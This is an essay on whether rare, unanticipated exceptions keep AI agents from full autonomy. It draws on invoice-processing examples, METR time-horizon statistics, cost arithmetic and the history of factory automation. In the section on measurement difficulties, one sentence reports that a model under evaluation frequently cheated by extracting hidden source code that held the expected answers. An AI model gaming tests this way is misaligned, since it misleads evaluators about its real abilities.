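# Exception handling as a limit on fully autonomous AI agents

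## What an exception is and why it might limit autonomy

Exception handling means dealing with cases that a normal procedure does not cover. Programmers use the term for code that responds to an irregular event, such as a division by zero. Office managers use it for handling the orders, claims and payments that staff pull out of the usual process. One argument about artificial intelligence is that exceptions, more than weak average performance, keep AI systems from working without people. On this view, a company would still need clerks to handle exceptions even if an AI system processed ordinary cases better than any clerk.

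Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. In offices, it long meant software that follows fixed rules. An AI agent is a newer kind of system, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools (such as a database, an email account or a payment system) and acting on the results. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that definitions vary, with OpenAI emphasizing independent work on a user's behalf and Anthropic emphasizing that a language model directs its own steps and use of tools.

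An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A crude agent that runs unwatched therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action. Full autonomy, roughly the top of that scale, means that nobody needs to complete, check or rescue the agent's work. An agent is not fully autonomous if a manager must approve its payments, even if the manager rarely refuses.

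### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the receiving record (what arrived), and pays if all three agree. One morning, three awkward invoices come in. The first duplicates an invoice the company paid last week. The second comes from a familiar supplier but in a new format. The third comes from a supplier that has merged with a competitor, so the invoice has a new name and bank account, while the purchase order still has the old name.

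The duplicate is an exception because the normal procedure (pay if everything matches) gives the wrong answer. It is also an anticipated exception, since accounts departments have always received duplicates and designers build checks for them. For example, the enterprise system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a component that looks for probable duplicates by approximate matching on several data points.

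The new format is better described as known variety, meaning differences between cases that designers foresaw but that take a lot of work to cover. The many options on a car pose the same problem for an assembly line. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) lists radical variation in layout between vendors and regions as one of the field's continuing problems. Known variety can make an automation project fail even when nothing unexpected happens, so such a failure is weak evidence about exceptions.

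The merger is an unanticipated exception if the designers wrote no specific rule, test or fallback for it. The same event can therefore be anticipated in one system and unanticipated in another. A firm with ten thousand suppliers regularly deals with mergers and probably has a form for them, while a firm with forty may never have dealt with one.

Faults and tasks that are ordinary but hard can both be mistaken for exceptions. In a fault, a tool breaks, as when the supplier database goes down or the payment system times out. The invoice itself is normal, and the usual fix is to repair the tool and try again. Reading a bank account number is an example of an ordinary but hard task. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) reports that AI models read international bank account numbers much less accurately than other fields, even on clean invoices, often confusing zero with the letters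 O or U. The field is routine, so the fix is a model that reads better. If agents fail mainly on tasks like this, the bottleneck is their average ability rather than exception handling.

It is safer to define an exception as a case that the normal procedure does not cover or covers wrongly, and to leave open whether a given agent can handle it. A well-known definition by Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, instead counts any case that a computer system cannot process correctly without manual intervention. That suited their purpose, which was to find out what people did around a supposedly automatic process, but here it would make the claim that exceptions limit autonomy true by definition.

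### Offices, workflow software and contracts

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied a case almost identical to the invoice example in the summer of 1979. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) sets out an accounting office's official procedure in seven steps, then follows a clerk and her supervisor through one past-due invoice that did not fit it. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that eight items had arrived, but the paid file held invoices for only two of them. The supplier was asking for payment on two more and calling that the final bill, which left four items unaccounted for.

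The clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was a second page with no first page, and that the tax on it was too large for the single item listed. The pair concluded that the four items must have been on the lost page and already paid for. The supervisor told her to ring the supplier for a copy. Once staff had worked out the history in this way, they paid as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards, so the file showed an orderly procedure.

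Suchman concluded that clerks produce, case by case, the smooth flow that appears on paper, and that a procedure does not contain the judgement needed to carry it out. She called trying to remove the gaps from written procedures "an endless task" and full automation of such work "neither possible nor desirable". These are broad conclusions to draw from one episode, and she presented the study as suggestive rather than exhaustive. The episode does show how much inference an apparently clerical task can take.

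Engineers of workflow software, which routes tasks through an organisation according to a model of the process, had to design for the same gaps. An early scheme, which *Modeling Process Exception Handling* credits to Eder and Liebhart (1995), distinguished basic failures, application failures, expected exceptions and unexpected exceptions. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) groups expected exceptions into five types: a task fails, a deadline passes, a needed person or piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or a case violates a constraint. For each type, the designer chooses what happens to the current task and the rest of the case, and whether to undo the effects, compensate for them or do nothing.

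Their framework requires designers to expect each type of exception so they can specify a handler for it, and requires the software to detect immediately that an exception has occurred and which type it is. Neither condition holds for the merged supplier. Mourão and Antunes describe unexpected exceptions as unpredicted situations for which the system can't suggest a solution, and they treat recovery as a problem for several people to solve together.

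Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible state of the world, and real contracts never do. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. Hart asks who has the right to decide matters the contract left out.

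*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the idea of incomplete contracts to AI agents. The objectives designers give an agent resemble a contract and have gaps for much the same reasons: designers cannot think of everything, specifying what they do think of takes time and money, and known techniques cannot implement some of what they intend. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) combines ideas about workflow and contracts, and describes unanticipated deviations from policy as ubiquitous in practice.

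Incomplete instructions are weaker evidence against autonomy than they first appear, because human employees also work under them and mostly manage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law, custom and culture, which supply terms that nobody wrote down. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday does not mention hurricanes, yet both sides understand that a hurricane which destroys the crop changes what the seller owes. The contract argument is therefore close to decisive against a program that can only follow its rules. If an agent's model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much about mergers and invoices, the argument shows only that the agent will need judgement, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has enough.

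In Hart's example, the power plant's managers cannot predict the dispute about ash, but they can predict that some dispute will arise and prepare for it. Similarly, a designer can tell the agent to pass anything strange to a person, which is called escalation. This works when a merged supplier's new name matches nothing in the database. It doesn't help when the supplier's invoice still shows the old name and an old account that the merged company no longer controls, because the invoice passes every check and the agent sends the money to the wrong place.

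### The argument and what would count against it

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Real work keeps producing unanticipated exceptions.
2. Automated systems mishandle these exceptions or fail to notice them.
3. The resulting losses, or the cost of the people kept on to prevent them, use up the savings from automation.
4. Automation therefore stops short of full autonomy.

It is harder than it sounds to establish how often surprises occur. Strong and Miller studied order processing at a large electronics manufacturer that handled about 100,000 orders a year and employed 100 people to move them through a mainly computerised process. Every order needed some manual intervention, but most of this work was routine. For example, the software assigned parts to the wrong plant in a quarter to a half of orders because the company had reorganised and nobody had yet rewritten the program. The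 staff knew the software's typical mistakes and corrected them quickly. These were gaps in the software rather than surprises to the staff, and a designer who had sat with them for a month could have listed most of the gaps.

That finding weakens the view that exceptions are rare and strange. It does not show how many strange ones there are, because Strong and Miller set random events aside and counted only exceptions that affected more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes each. Measuring the rate at which new types of exception appear in a process would be more informative. If designers kept adding rules and that rate fell to almost nothing and stayed there, the first premise would be false for that process. Reorganisations like the manufacturer's are a reason to doubt that it would stay there, because they create cases that did not exist when designers wrote the software.

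AI agents might differ most from older software in whether they mishandle exceptions. *TRACE* (2026) gives a worked example of a silent failure. An agent processes a $45,000 invoice under an outdated written procedure. Current policy requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The supplier's record is flagged as requiring this review, and the purchase order shows that procurement approval is pending. An attentive clerk might have stopped at either signal, but the old procedure does not tell the agent to check the flag, and the agent judges that the supplier is good to proceed and that the order matches.

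Evidence against this premise would come from tests in which agents resolve or escalate kinds of exception their builders never saw, and do so about as well as experienced staff. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a roughly similar task. An AI model must build a tool that flags supplier invoices for human review, using development data with every example of several fault types removed. The tool is then scored on 60 new invoices, with equal weight given to catching the bad ones and to overall accuracy. The test is still easier than real work because the builder can ask a simulated stakeholder for the decision rule, whereas with the merged supplier there may be nobody who has thought about the question.

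Such tests should judge agents against human performance, which is imperfect. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, 8% of orders left the process with an exception that staff had missed. If an agent missed as many, and its misses cost no more on average, its errors would not be a reason to keep people in the process.

The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) reports how many people handled exceptions at a large American bank it calls Cabot. About 3% of cheques needed individual attention because of closed accounts, overdrafts, stop-payment orders, large amounts or suspected fraud. In the mid-1990s the bank had 650 people handling 65,000 of these a day, and it still had 470 after a reorganisation and new imaging technology. Routine deposit processing took 53 workers per million cheques, or about 150 people for the bank's 2.8 million cheques a day, if the ratio refers to daily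 volume. On that reading, exceptions occupied about three times as many staff as routine processing, even after the reorganisation.

The same figures can also support the opposite conclusion. The exceptions department shrank by 28%, and about two-thirds of its productivity gain came from regrouping the work by customer account instead of by type of exception, which required no new automation. Cabot's exceptions were all of familiar types, so they show what anticipated exceptions cost but provide little evidence about unanticipated ones. The third premise would be false for any company whose accounts showed a lasting saving after subtracting the cost of every reviewer and error.

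Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. A company might remove exceptions by changing the work, for instance by accepting supplier invoices only through a fixed electronic form. Strong and Miller found a limit to this at the manufacturer. Its contracts barred customers from changing orders within 30 days of delivery, but customers could always refuse the goods, so changes continued and the software's controls only made them slower to process. A person's presence in a process also doesn't show that exceptions are the reason. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, and a company may want a human approver so that someone is accountable. The clearest evidence against the conclusion would be a process that deals with the outside world and runs profitably for years without anyone approving, reviewing or rescuing its work.

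### Technical and economic limits

"Exceptions prevent full autonomy" can mean that the system cannot handle them, a technical limit, or that making it able to would cost more than it saves, an economic one. A rule for merged suppliers is easy to write, but writing and maintaining rules for a thousand similarly rare events may never save enough to cover the cost. The manufacturer Strong and Miller studied normally required an automated system to handle 95% of cases before going into use, but it accepted 80% for its largest products, where the remaining orders were complex, few and perhaps unique, and people could handle them more cheaply. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's similar judgement that, for most business processes, the work of making today's agents reliable often outweighs the benefit.

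An economic limit eases as models and engineering get cheaper, while a technical limit eases only when models gain new abilities. Either could be temporary. Suchman argued for a permanent limit, because no procedure contains its own interpretation and someone must always supply it. She assumed that a human would do so, which was reasonable in 1983 but is now disputed. Forecasts of lasting technical limits also have a poor record. The Boston Fed article listed steering a vehicle through traffic among the tasks that machines were unlikely to take over any time soon, and robotaxis now do it for paying passengers.

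## The arithmetic of rare failures

A low error rate can still produce frequent failure when a task has many steps. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, which rises to about 90% at 99.9% per step.

This formula treats every error as fatal. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. Success over 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

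How much an agent can recover depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, reports that success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, much as the formula predicts. Among the three kinds of step-by-step task it compares, success fell fastest in one involving a cipher, where a single misapplied edit spoils every later step however well the model reasons afterwards. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as the model's ability.

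The formula also treats errors as evenly spread across tasks, which is unlikely if exceptions cause many of the errors. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, which involves an exception. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% the formula gives. It almost always fails the remaining tasks, and running it on them again won't help much.

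### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide into countable steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They ran agents on software tasks of different lengths and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty rather than running time, since agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

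In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested that these curves arise because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. With this constant hazard rate, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

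By the same formula, the horizon for any required success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of less than a minute. A company that can tolerate at most one failure in a hundred could therefore use this agent unsupervised only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, even though the agent can often do much longer ones.

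Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord noted that this apparent advantage might only be a result of pooling people of different ability.

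### How well the model fits

The early data were close to Ord's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Kwa and colleagues' first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, and it would be about a third under a constant hazard. By February 2026, however, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

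This change makes a large difference at high reliability. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon if the hazard is constant | Horizon if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, the log-logistic's 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and the data don't show which estimate is right. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

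A constant hazard fits more recent models less well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A constant hazard would then predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR put it at a little over an hour.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the falling hazard in METR's curves cannot support the conclusion that agents get safer as they work, perhaps by recovering from errors. The hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, as long as some kinds of task have a much higher hazard than others. Nearly all the successes among long tasks then come from the easier kinds, where success declines slowly, so the combined curve flattens out.

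Tasks do seem to differ in this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of tasks, rather than the 25% expected if every run were an independent coin flip. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, which fits the idea of exceptions better than a steady rate of random slips.

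Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate what happens within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the hazard rises as a task goes on, as it would if errors compounded. But the estimates would look the same if long tasks were harder for agents, minute for minute. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. All of these results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, so it remains unclear whether agents recover well from errors on long tasks.

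The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks taking two minutes, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range. The nine-minute estimate falls within the range, where an extra minute of human time adds very little difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling rate was much more stable.

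METR now has trouble measuring even the 50% horizon of the strongest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that those above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how evaluators treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

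Horizons may be much shorter in ordinary work, which is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Its comparison with METR's trend relies on a reconstruction from another capability index, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Critics also pointed out that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do one task in ten, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

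### Why tests miss the long tail

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that wants to know whether its invoice agent is 99% reliable has a similar problem.

Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 invoices and it makes no mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰), so the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need the agent to process 3,000 invoices in a row without a mistake.

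The rule applies only to independent trials drawn from the same work that the agent will later do. Running 50 invoices six times each provides less evidence than testing 300 different invoices. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that repeated runs of a task in METR's data all had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. If the six runs always agreed, the company would have only 50 independent trials and could rule out only error rates above 6%. It would learn even less about how the agent would handle next year's mergers if it tested the agent on tidy invoices from last year.

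Even a test that finds errors may do little to reduce them if there are many kinds of exceptions. Suppose 2% of invoices are exceptions, made up of 2,000 kinds that each turn up once in 100,000 invoices. A test of 300 invoices would include about six exceptions, probably all different. Engineers who fixed all six kinds perfectly would lower the exception rate from 2% to 1.994%. They would need to test about 300,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of finding any particular kind.

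A company can estimate the probability that its next case will be of a new kind, even without knowing how many kinds of exception exist. Alan Turing worked out a method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of cases on record and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If someone removed a case at random from the record, its kind would be missing from the rest only if it had appeared just once, so N₁/N is the share of recorded cases that are new compared with all the others.

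With the 2,000 kinds above, a month's record of 10,000 invoices would contain about 200 exceptions, of which about 180 would be the only example of their kind. The estimated rate of surprises is then 180/10,000, or 1.8%, so a month of work has barely reduced it from the initial 2%. If only five of the 200 exceptions were unique, the estimate would be 0.05%, and the company could reasonably conclude that it had met nearly all the common kinds.

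This is an easy way to measure the rate at which work produces new kinds of exception, which is the subject of the argument's first premise. But the answer depends on how finely someone sorts exceptions into kinds, and the record omits any exception that nobody noticed. The estimate also describes the process that produced the record, so a reorganisation or a new law can suddenly make it out of date.

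### What an unnoticed exception costs

An imperfect agent can still be worth using if it costs less than the alternative, including the cost of its errors. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month. Clerks process them for $5 each, or $50,000, and an agent does so for $0.20 each, or $2,000, so the agent saves $48,000 a month before the cost of errors. Suppose also that 2% of invoices are exceptions, that repairing an unnoticed error costs $500, and that passing an exception to a person costs $20.

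If the agent notices none of the 200 exceptions and gets them all wrong, the errors cost $100,000 and the company loses $52,000 a month compared with using clerks. If it notices and escalates all of them, the escalations cost $4,000. Each exception the agent notices saves $480, so it needs to notice about 54% of them for the company to break even.

An agent with no human backup could also break even. At $500 per error, the losses cancel a saving of $4.80 per invoice when 0.96% of invoices go wrong, so the agent would have to resolve 52% of the exceptions correctly. In this example, full autonomy requires a moderately capable agent rather than a flawless one. The required standard rises quickly with the cost of an error. At $5,000 per error, the agent would have to get fewer than one invoice in a thousand wrong to break even, and the company would need more than 3,000 error-free tests to be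 confident that it met this standard.

Clerks make errors too. If they missed one exception in ten, those errors would already cost the company $10,000 a month, and the agent would need to notice only about 44% of exceptions.

An agent can notice more exceptions by escalating anything slightly unusual, but it will also raise more false alarms. Because 98% of invoices are ordinary, even a low false-alarm rate produces many of them. If the agent flags 90% of exceptions and 5% of ordinary invoices, it sends people 180 real exceptions and 490 false alarms a month. The false alarms cost $9,800. They may also make reviewers less attentive, which affects where designers should set the threshold for escalation.

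The company must also have someone available to handle these cases. The $20 covers the time spent on each one, but not the cost of keeping people trained, familiar with the suppliers and free to respond. If this standby capacity costs $12,000 a month, the results are as follows.

| Exceptions noticed | Ordinary invoices flagged | Standby cost | Monthly gain or loss compared with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
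| 0% | 0% | $0 | −$52,000 |
| 90% | 0% | $0 | +$34,400 |
| 90% | 5% | $0 | +$24,600 |
| 90% | 5% | $12,000 | +$12,600 |
| 70% | 5% | $12,000 | −$6,600 |

With false alarms and standby staff included, the agent must notice about 77% of exceptions to break even. The standby cost also favours large companies. An agent that notices 90% of exceptions and flags 5% of ordinary invoices saves $2.46 per invoice before the standby cost, so a company needs about 4,900 invoices a month to cover that cost. A smaller company might do better to keep its clerks or to share standby staff with other companies through an outside service.

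The $500 average may hide the most important errors. If one unnoticed error in a thousand cost $500,000, the average would double to about $1,000, and the break-even point before false alarms and standby costs would rise from 54% to 78%. Even if the agent noticed no exceptions, an error of that size would occur only about once every five months, so a one-month trial would probably miss it and make the agent look much cheaper than it was.

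Companies can sometimes get reliable results on longer tasks by running the agent several times and keeping a successful result. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life model with the cost of running agents. Human cost rises in proportion to a task's length, but the agent's cost per success rises exponentially, because longer tasks need more attempts. If an attempt costs a hundredth as much as a person's work, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 6.6 half-lives. Cutting the cost of each attempt by another factor of ten adds only 3.3 half-lives.

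That calculation assumes that each retry has a fresh chance of success and that recognising a success costs nothing. Neither assumption holds for many exceptions. An agent that always fails at a certain kind of task will fail on every retry, and a wrong invoice that passes every check looks like a success. Paying for more runs is therefore a much better remedy for random errors than for unnoticed exceptions.

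### Learning each exception once

The best reply to this argument is that a mistake in software can be fixed permanently. A clerk who learns to recognise a merged supplier may teach a few colleagues, but the knowledge may be lost when they leave. If an AI company fixes its agent's failure to recognise merged suppliers, every copy can have the fix the next day.

In the example with 2,000 equally rare kinds of exception, suppose that an agent mishandles each kind the first time and never again. After n invoices, the rate of exceptions it has not yet learned is about 2% × e^(−n/100,000). For one company with 10,000 invoices a month, it takes about seven months for this rate to fall below 0.96%, where the agent breaks even without human backup. If a hundred such companies share what their agents learn, it takes about two days. On these assumptions, rare failures delay full autonomy but don't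 prevent it, and the delay is shortest for widely used systems.

Some kinds of real exceptions are probably more common than others, which slows learning. The agent soon learns the frequent kinds and is left with ever rarer ones. If the rate of new kinds fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, for instance, a hundred times as many cases would reduce it only tenfold. A company could see how fast its own rate was falling by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once, as Good and Turing proposed.

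Changes in the environment impose a more lasting limit. Suppose that new laws, products and frauds create 20 new kinds of exception each month. Even an agent that learned instantly would mishandle each kind once, so in the long run it would make about 20 errors a month. If all hundred companies face the same 20 kinds and share what their agents learn, they would make 20 errors in a million invoices, a negligible cost at $500 each. If each company creates its own 20 kinds by reorganising departments or signing unusual contracts, sharing doesn't help, and each would have 20 errors in 10,000 invoices. At $500 per error, that would cost each company $10,000 a month, which the agent's savings would still cover, but at $5,000 per error the cost would be $100,000, which would exceed the savings.

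Much therefore depends on whether new exceptions are shared by many users or specific to each. A change in tax law affects many users, while the reorganisation at Strong and Miller's manufacturer was specific to that company. It also matters whether fixes last, because a new version of a model may handle an old exception differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

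Someone must also notice an error before anyone can learn from it. When an agent pays a merged supplier's old account, the mistake may go unnoticed until the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. If a hundred companies share an agent and together receive a million invoices a month, an exception that occurs once in 100,000 invoices turns up ten times a month. If three months pass before anyone traces the first complaint to its cause, the agent will have made the same mistake about 30 times.

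## Factories that removed their automation

Several large manufacturers have spent heavily on robots and then given some of the work back to people. These rollbacks are useful evidence because a company that has already paid for machines would normally want to keep using them. But a rollback supports the argument about exceptions only if exceptions caused it, and there are three other likely causes. The work may involve variety known in advance, such as a long list of options. The technology may be immature, so the machines fail even on normal cases. Or the machines may work but cost too much for the labour they save and the number of products the company can sell.

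Most of the well-known cases come from the car industry. In the 1970s and 1980s, robots took over much of the welding in body shops, which join metal panels into car bodies. Final assembly, where workers fit the engine, seats, windows and other components into the painted body, stayed mostly manual. The best-known rollbacks followed attempts to automate it.

### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second annual loss in its history. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes how GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982, the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production. Another plant opened in 1985 at Hamtramck in Detroit. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless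 vehicles to carry parts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*.

The University of Texas' *Results* reports that robots at GM's Hamtramck plant damaged each other, smashed cars, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere, and that the driverless vehicles often broke down. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time. Many of GM's new high-tech plants ran below capacity for a year or more.

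GM and Ford reduced automation in final assembly when they launched new models from the mid-1990s, according to Krzywdzinski's *Automation, digitalization, and changes in occupational structures in the automobile industry* (2020). They still used machines to join the body to the drivetrain and to glue in windows.

GM had already seen at a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, that it could do without most of the robots. Toyota's managers ran an old GM plant there without making it high-tech. They simplified job classifications, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line. The plant matched the productivity of GM's high-tech factories, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, which suggests that management was part of GM's problem. The University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* adds that GM moved too fast for its staff to master the new machines.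 Since the robots failed on ordinary cars, immature technology explains the trouble at Hamtramck better than exceptions do.

Estimates of what GM spent differ by more than a factor of two, and none gives the cost of the robots separately. Assembly Magazine gives $40 billion and describes it as a capital spending programme. The University of Texas gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987, which paid for re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* says the strategy cost nearly $45 billion, while Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) says GM spent $90 billion over ten years trying to build factories that could run without people. Much of this money must have gone on buildings and equipment that any carmaker needs, so the failed automation probably cost far less than the lowest estimate.

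### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen opened Hall 54 at its Wolfsburg plant in 1983 and automated 25% of final assembly there, when the world average was below 5%. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler, 2014) describes robots that tightened screws, bent brake lines into shape, installed the battery, fuel tank and engine, put in the spare wheel and closed the tailgate. The number of workers fell from 5,000 to 4,000.

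The robots worked only if everything fitted to within a tenth of a millimetre, and often it didn't. A robot could not reject a screw with a badly cut thread, so it drove the screw in anyway. The monitoring system then lit a red lamp and stopped the process until someone found and fixed the problem. The assembly lines kept stopping, and production engineers began calling the place *Hölle 54*, or Hell 54.

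Volkswagen had anticipated exceptions such as bad screws. Its system tested each screw joint, and the company had trained 85 operators to diagnose faults and employed another 130 people to maintain the robots. But it misjudged how often these workers would have to step in. Stopping the assembly line was also expensive because it held up every car behind the fault, whereas the invoice agent in the earlier example can escalate one case while the other invoices go ahead.

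Heßler argues that the robots lacked a kind of judgement that workers gain from experience, such as being able to tell whether a screw is usable or why a part doesn't fit. Better sensors might have supplied some of it, but by 1986 Volkswagen had concluded that robot sensors took a lot of effort and that it could find cheaper practical solutions.

Volkswagen kept much of the automation in Hall 54 but gave up its plan to go much further, though accounts often treat the hall as a simple failure. A 1988 trade report reproduced by Zwischengas still put the level of automation at 25% and praised the quality of the work. Krzywdzinski reports that assembly automation at Wolfsburg rose from 30% to 33% with a new version of the Golf in 1997, and a guide told Heßler in 2014 that Hall 54 was at about 30%.

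### Toyota's manual-first rule

Toyota reduced its assembly automation in the 1990s mainly because of fixed costs, and surprises on the line had little to do with it. At its highly automated Tahara plant, machines did about 15% of final assembly in 1993. When the economy slowed, plants like this had too much capacity and could not cut their fixed costs. A company can reduce overtime or move workers elsewhere when sales fall, but it has to pay for its robots even when they are idle.

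Toyota designed its next plant, in Kyushu, with very little assembly automation, although the body shop was about as automated as Tahara's. One of the two assembly shops at Toyota's Takaoka plant now has no automation, so the company can rearrange the workstations very quickly. Cost and demand seem to be the main causes of this rollback. However, Krzywdzinski's evidence comes mostly from the trade press, which is a better guide to the industry's direction than to how any one company made its decisions.

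Toyota later adopted a policy of starting with manual work. It came from Mitsuru Kawai, who joined the company at 15 and rose from its forging shop to head of manufacturing. In *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness*, Kawai (2018) explains that people first establish the whole process by hand, and Toyota then introduces machines that are simple, compact, flexible and cheap. He told Bork (2018), in *Automotive manufacturing requires human innovation*, that starting with automation produces complex, expensive systems that often stand idle. Another of his reasons, given in Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*, is that today's machines cannot train the next generation of machines.

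Kawai also applied the rule to lines that Toyota had already automated. He noticed that the robots welding the base of the Land Cruiser were leaving seams that were too wide and had some defects, so he shut down the line and had people weld instead. They could see whether the groove between the parts was a millimetre wide or half a millimetre, and they adjusted the weld to suit. Toyota used 10% less welding wire as a result. The workers then programmed the robots themselves, and the robots went back into service. Three employees used to re-weld the seams, and now one employee checks them.

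The uneven groove may be the best example of an unanticipated exception in any of these factories, because the robots' normal procedure handled it wrongly and nobody seems to have planned for it. Toyota also solved this problem more completely than any of the others. People worked out how to handle the variation and put what they had learned into the program, much as an AI company might correct an agent's mistake once and apply the correction to every copy.

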